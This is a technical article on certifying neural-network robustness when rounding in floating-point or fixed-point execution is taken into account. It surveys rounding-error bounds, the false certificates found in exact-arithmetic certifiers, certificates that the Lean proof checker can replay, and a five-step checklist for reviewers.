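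The other is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole number of small units, such as 1/65,536. Whole numbers add exactly, so the order of addition makes no difference as long as nothing overflows. Rounding occurs only when the program shortens a product, and the error has a known limit. Order can still affect the result on processors that clamp an overflowing sum to the largest value they can hold. With signed 8-bit numbers, which go up to 127, such a processor computes 100 + 100 − 100 as 127 − 100 = 27, but 100 − 100 + 100 as 100. A verifier therefore has to prove that no partial sum overflows.

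A third way allows any order and accepts wider intervals. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, relies on a classical result of numerical analysis. When a program adds n products wⱼaⱼ with ordinary rounding, its error is at most

γₙ × (|w₁a₁| + … + |wₙaₙ|), with γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

whatever order it adds them in. Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. (The full result has another, minute term for products close to zero, and it assumes that nothing overflows.) For a neuron with 784 inputs, the precision of the format makes a huge difference:

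| Format | u | γ₇₈₄ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.47 |
| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.000047 |
| 64-bit | 2⁻⁵³ | 0.000000000000087 |

Step bounds can use this result directly. In each layer, the verifier computes the pre-activation interval as usual, then widens both ends by the error limit, counting the bias as one more product. It also needs a proven limit e on the error of the program's own sigmoid, so that it can lower every lower step by e and raise every upper step by e. The ideal value at any input lies between the original steps, and the program's value is within e of it, so the adjusted steps bound both values even if the program's sigmoid is not increasing. With both changes, the induction over layers applies to the program's values.

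For a sigmoid network in 32-bit arithmetic, allowing for rounding adds little width to the intervals in one layer. Suppose a neuron has 784 inputs between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of its weights sum to 10. Rounding shifts its pre-activation by at most about 0.0005 and its output by about 0.0001. A step in the 34-piece table with equal output spacing is 0.0294 high, about 250 times the shift in output. The extra width can still push the end of an interval past a cut point, which widens the output interval by a whole step, and it propagates through later layers as step error does.

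### What certification costs when it covers rounding

Murray applies the error limit to a different kind of certifier, based on Lipschitz constants. The margin is the gap between the network's score for its chosen class and its score for a rival class, and a Lipschitz constant L limits how fast this margin can change as the input moves. In exact arithmetic, if the margin at an input x is greater than Lε, no input within distance ε of x can get the rival's label.

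The argument breaks down for a floating-point program. Rounding can move its output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so the program has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore compares the program at x with the program at a nearby input x′ in three stages:

1. From the program's margin at x to the ideal margin at x, which costs at most a rounding error E₁.
2. From the ideal margin at x to the ideal margin at x′, which costs at most Lε.
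3. From the ideal margin at x′ to the program's margin at x′, which costs at most a rounding error E₂ that holds for every x′ within distance ε.

If the program's computed margin at x exceeds E₁ + Lε + E₂ for every rival class, the program gives every representable input within ε of x the same label. Separate checks rule out overflow.

Lipschitz constants usually overstate how much a network's output can change, but this slack does not always absorb rounding errors, so a certifier still needs the rounding terms. Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and others that is formally verified and calculates in exact fractions. For each of three networks, a search found 30 false certificates, in which the 32-bit program gave a different label to an input inside the certified distance. These distances were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally use, from 0.141 to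 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none.

That changed when Murray deliberately altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the search now refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits, 2.5% of those for images of clothing and 7.9% of those for CIFAR-10. If a network was trained honestly and the property has a wide margin, a proof in exact arithmetic probably holds for the program too. The proof is weaker evidence if the margin is narrow or the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat.

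Covering the rounding lowered the percentage of images certified only modestly on most networks. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. It compares the version of Murray's certifier that also measures a 64-bit run of the network with GPUPoly, an implementation of DeepPoly for graphics processors. The GPUPoly figures are for a smaller set of perturbations, which makes its task easier.

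| Data | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit program | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, its 32-bit mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

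GPUPoly's 32-bit mode also does its own calculations in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray tried a less conservative version that calculates in 64 bits and allows only for the program's rounding. It recovered some of the loss but still certified only 3.00% on CIFAR-10. Murray's explanation is that GPUPoly adds an allowance to every product, and these allowances multiply from layer to layer, whereas the Lipschitz method adds one allowance to the final margin. Interval propagation also adds an allowance for each product, so it may have the same problem on deep networks.

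Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, but both failed to certify anything in 16-bit. Running the verifier in 64-bit arithmetic is therefore sensible, even when the network uses 32-bit arithmetic.

Murray's theorem does not yet cover the sigmoid or tanh. It requires that a computer can evaluate the activation without rounding, as it can with ReLU, and that the activation returns 0 for an input of 0. The sigmoid fails both conditions and tanh fails the first. Murray expects that allowing for rounding in the activation would add one term to the error bound.

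Few other tools attempt this. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and several other verifiers assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World*, however, says the CROWN family's bounds are sound for the ideal network. Both papers say this soundness does not extend to the program that implements the network.

### Certificates that a proof checker can replay

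A verifier is a large program, and its users have to trust that it contains no mistakes. Certificates reduce the amount of code they have to trust, because the verifier records its intermediate results and a much smaller program checks them.

An interval certificate lists one interval for every node of the network. The checker visits the nodes in order. At each one it applies the rule for that operation to the listed intervals of the incoming values and confirms that the result fits inside the node's own listed interval. If every node passes, the same induction that proves interval propagation sound shows that the list encloses every value in the network, no matter how the verifier found the intervals.

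For the small network y = σ(2x − 1) − σ(x) on [0, 1], two decimals are enough to prove y < 0.25:

| Node | Listed interval | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 2x − 1 | [−1, 1] | 2·0 − 1 ≥ −1 and 2·1 − 1 ≤ 1 |
| a₁ = σ(z₁) | [0.26, 0.74] | σ(−1) ≥ 0.26 and σ(1) ≤ 0.74 |
| a₂ = σ(x) | [0.50, 0.74] | σ(0) ≥ 0.50 and σ(1) ≤ 0.74 |
| y = a₁ − a₂ | [−0.48, 0.24] | 0.26 − 0.74 ≥ −0.48 and 0.74 − 0.50 ≤ 0.24 |

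If someone copied 0.73 from the textbook as the upper end of a₁ or a₂, the checker would reject that line because σ(1), about 0.7311, exceeds it.

TorchLean, the system by George and colleagues, implements this scheme in the proof checker Lean. It guarantees that if the checker accepts the certificate, the property holds for the function that the graph defines.

That guarantee assumes that the graph in Lean is the network in question, that the input box is the right one and that each operation has a proven interval rule. It also depends on the kind of arithmetic:

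| Arithmetic in TorchLean | What Lean proves | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | Theorems about the ideal network | That the program behaves like the ideal network |
| Intervals | That the available rules enclose the true results | Any operation without a proven rule |
| A 32-bit model defined in Lean | Rounding and outward-rounded intervals for the basic operations | That the hardware matches the model |
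| Arb's bounds on functions such as e^x | Nothing about how Arb obtains them | That Arb is correct |
| Lean's fast built-in numbers and graphics processors | Nothing about their rounding | That they behave as specified, which tests can support |

The proofs that link the 32-bit model to exact arithmetic with rounding leave out overflow and NaN. For a sigmoid or tanh network, the guarantee is weakest at the activations, because rigorous values of the exponential come from Arb, which is outside Lean's proofs. TorchLean's theorems cover the gradients of sigmoid, tanh and SiLU, but they don't imply that the intervals for these functions are correct. TorchLean's format for α,β-CROWN certificates is built around ReLU.

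The examples so far are small, and interval propagation did poorly on the hardest of them. It proved none of 30 robustness problems for handwritten digits, while two sloped-line methods proved six each. These runs used Lean's fast built-in numbers, so their results depend on an unproved assumption about the verifier's own rounding. Calculating with the 32-bit model is far slower. One step in the design of a controller took about 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

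Other projects have proved different steps, but none has proved every step from a sigmoid network to the program that runs it. Tobler's certifier has verified code and does no rounding itself, but it assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, which is why Murray could find false certificates. Its use of exact fractions also made it slow. Computing the constants for one layer of the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours, while Murray's version, which uses 64-bit numbers and tracks the error, took under 20 seconds for the whole network. Murray proved the theory, including the rounding, in the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq), but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. George and colleagues also cite tools by Brucker and Stell that import networks into the proof checker Isabelle, and work in Coq on piecewise-linear activations.

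### Checks for a reviewer

Someone who has to judge a claim based on step bounds can work through five checks, starting with the quickest.

1. Recompute the activation at every cut point. Use a library with proven error bounds, and confirm that each stored lower value is at or below the true one and each stored upper value at or above it. For an increasing activation whose pieces cover the whole line, this proves that the table is sound for the ideal function. A table for SiLU or GELU also needs its turning point checked. In the textbook example, this check finds both errors with a handful of comparisons. It cannot show that the program looks up the right piece, or that its own sigmoid stays within the steps.

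2. Test the points beside each cut. Run the actual lookup at the cut point and at the floating-point numbers immediately before and after it, and add a few extreme inputs such as 40 and −800. This is good at finding missing pieces, strict inequalities and indices that are off by one. Passing it does not prove that the lookup works everywhere else. For a 32-bit activation, though, we can simply test every input. There are about 4.3 billion, which takes around seven minutes at ten million per second. Compared against reference values with proven error bounds, such a run is a proof for that program on that machine, and it also gives the error limit e.

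3. Sample inputs from the box and look for escapes. Run the deployed program, not a copy made for the verifier, and compare every neuron's value with its interval. Looking only at the final output is much less sensitive, because a loose output interval can hide an error in an earlier layer. It is worth including the corners of the box, inputs found by an attack, and different batch sizes. A single escape proves that the bounds are unsound for the program. The absence of escapes proves very little. After 10,000 random inputs without one, we can be 95% confident only that escapes make up less than about 0.03% of what we are sampling from. Small rounding errors are especially easy to miss. If a table had 0.7310 as its upper step at 1, where the true value is 0.73106, then 1,000 random points between −8 and 8 would reveal the error less than 2% of the time, whereas the first check always would.

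4. Confirm the rounding modes. Rounded up, 1 + 2⁻⁶⁰ must come out greater than 1, and rounded down it must be exactly 1. Have the verifier compute this while it runs, with the same compiler settings and in the same threads that do the real work. A compiler may calculate constants in advance with ordinary rounding, and a graphics processor ignores the rounding mode of the main processor. We also need to know whether the deployed program replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray avoided running the networks in TensorFlow because its 32-bit code does this. These tests show that the right mode was active at the places tested, but they cannot show that every operation in the verifier used it.

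5. Re-check the certificate with independent code. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, or a whole number, so a short program can check the weighted sums in exact fractions without any rounding. For the activations it needs only the values confirmed in the first check. If all the nodes pass and the checker is correct, the property holds for the ideal network described in the file, even if the original verifier was full of mistakes. To cover the program as well, the certificate must include allowances for the program's rounding. The checker also cannot tell whether the file describes the right network. If an export tool shortened the weights to six decimals or the input box uses the wrong scale for the pixels, the original verifier and the independent checker will agree about the wrong problem, so the reviewer should compare the weights and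 the input scaling with those in the deployed program.
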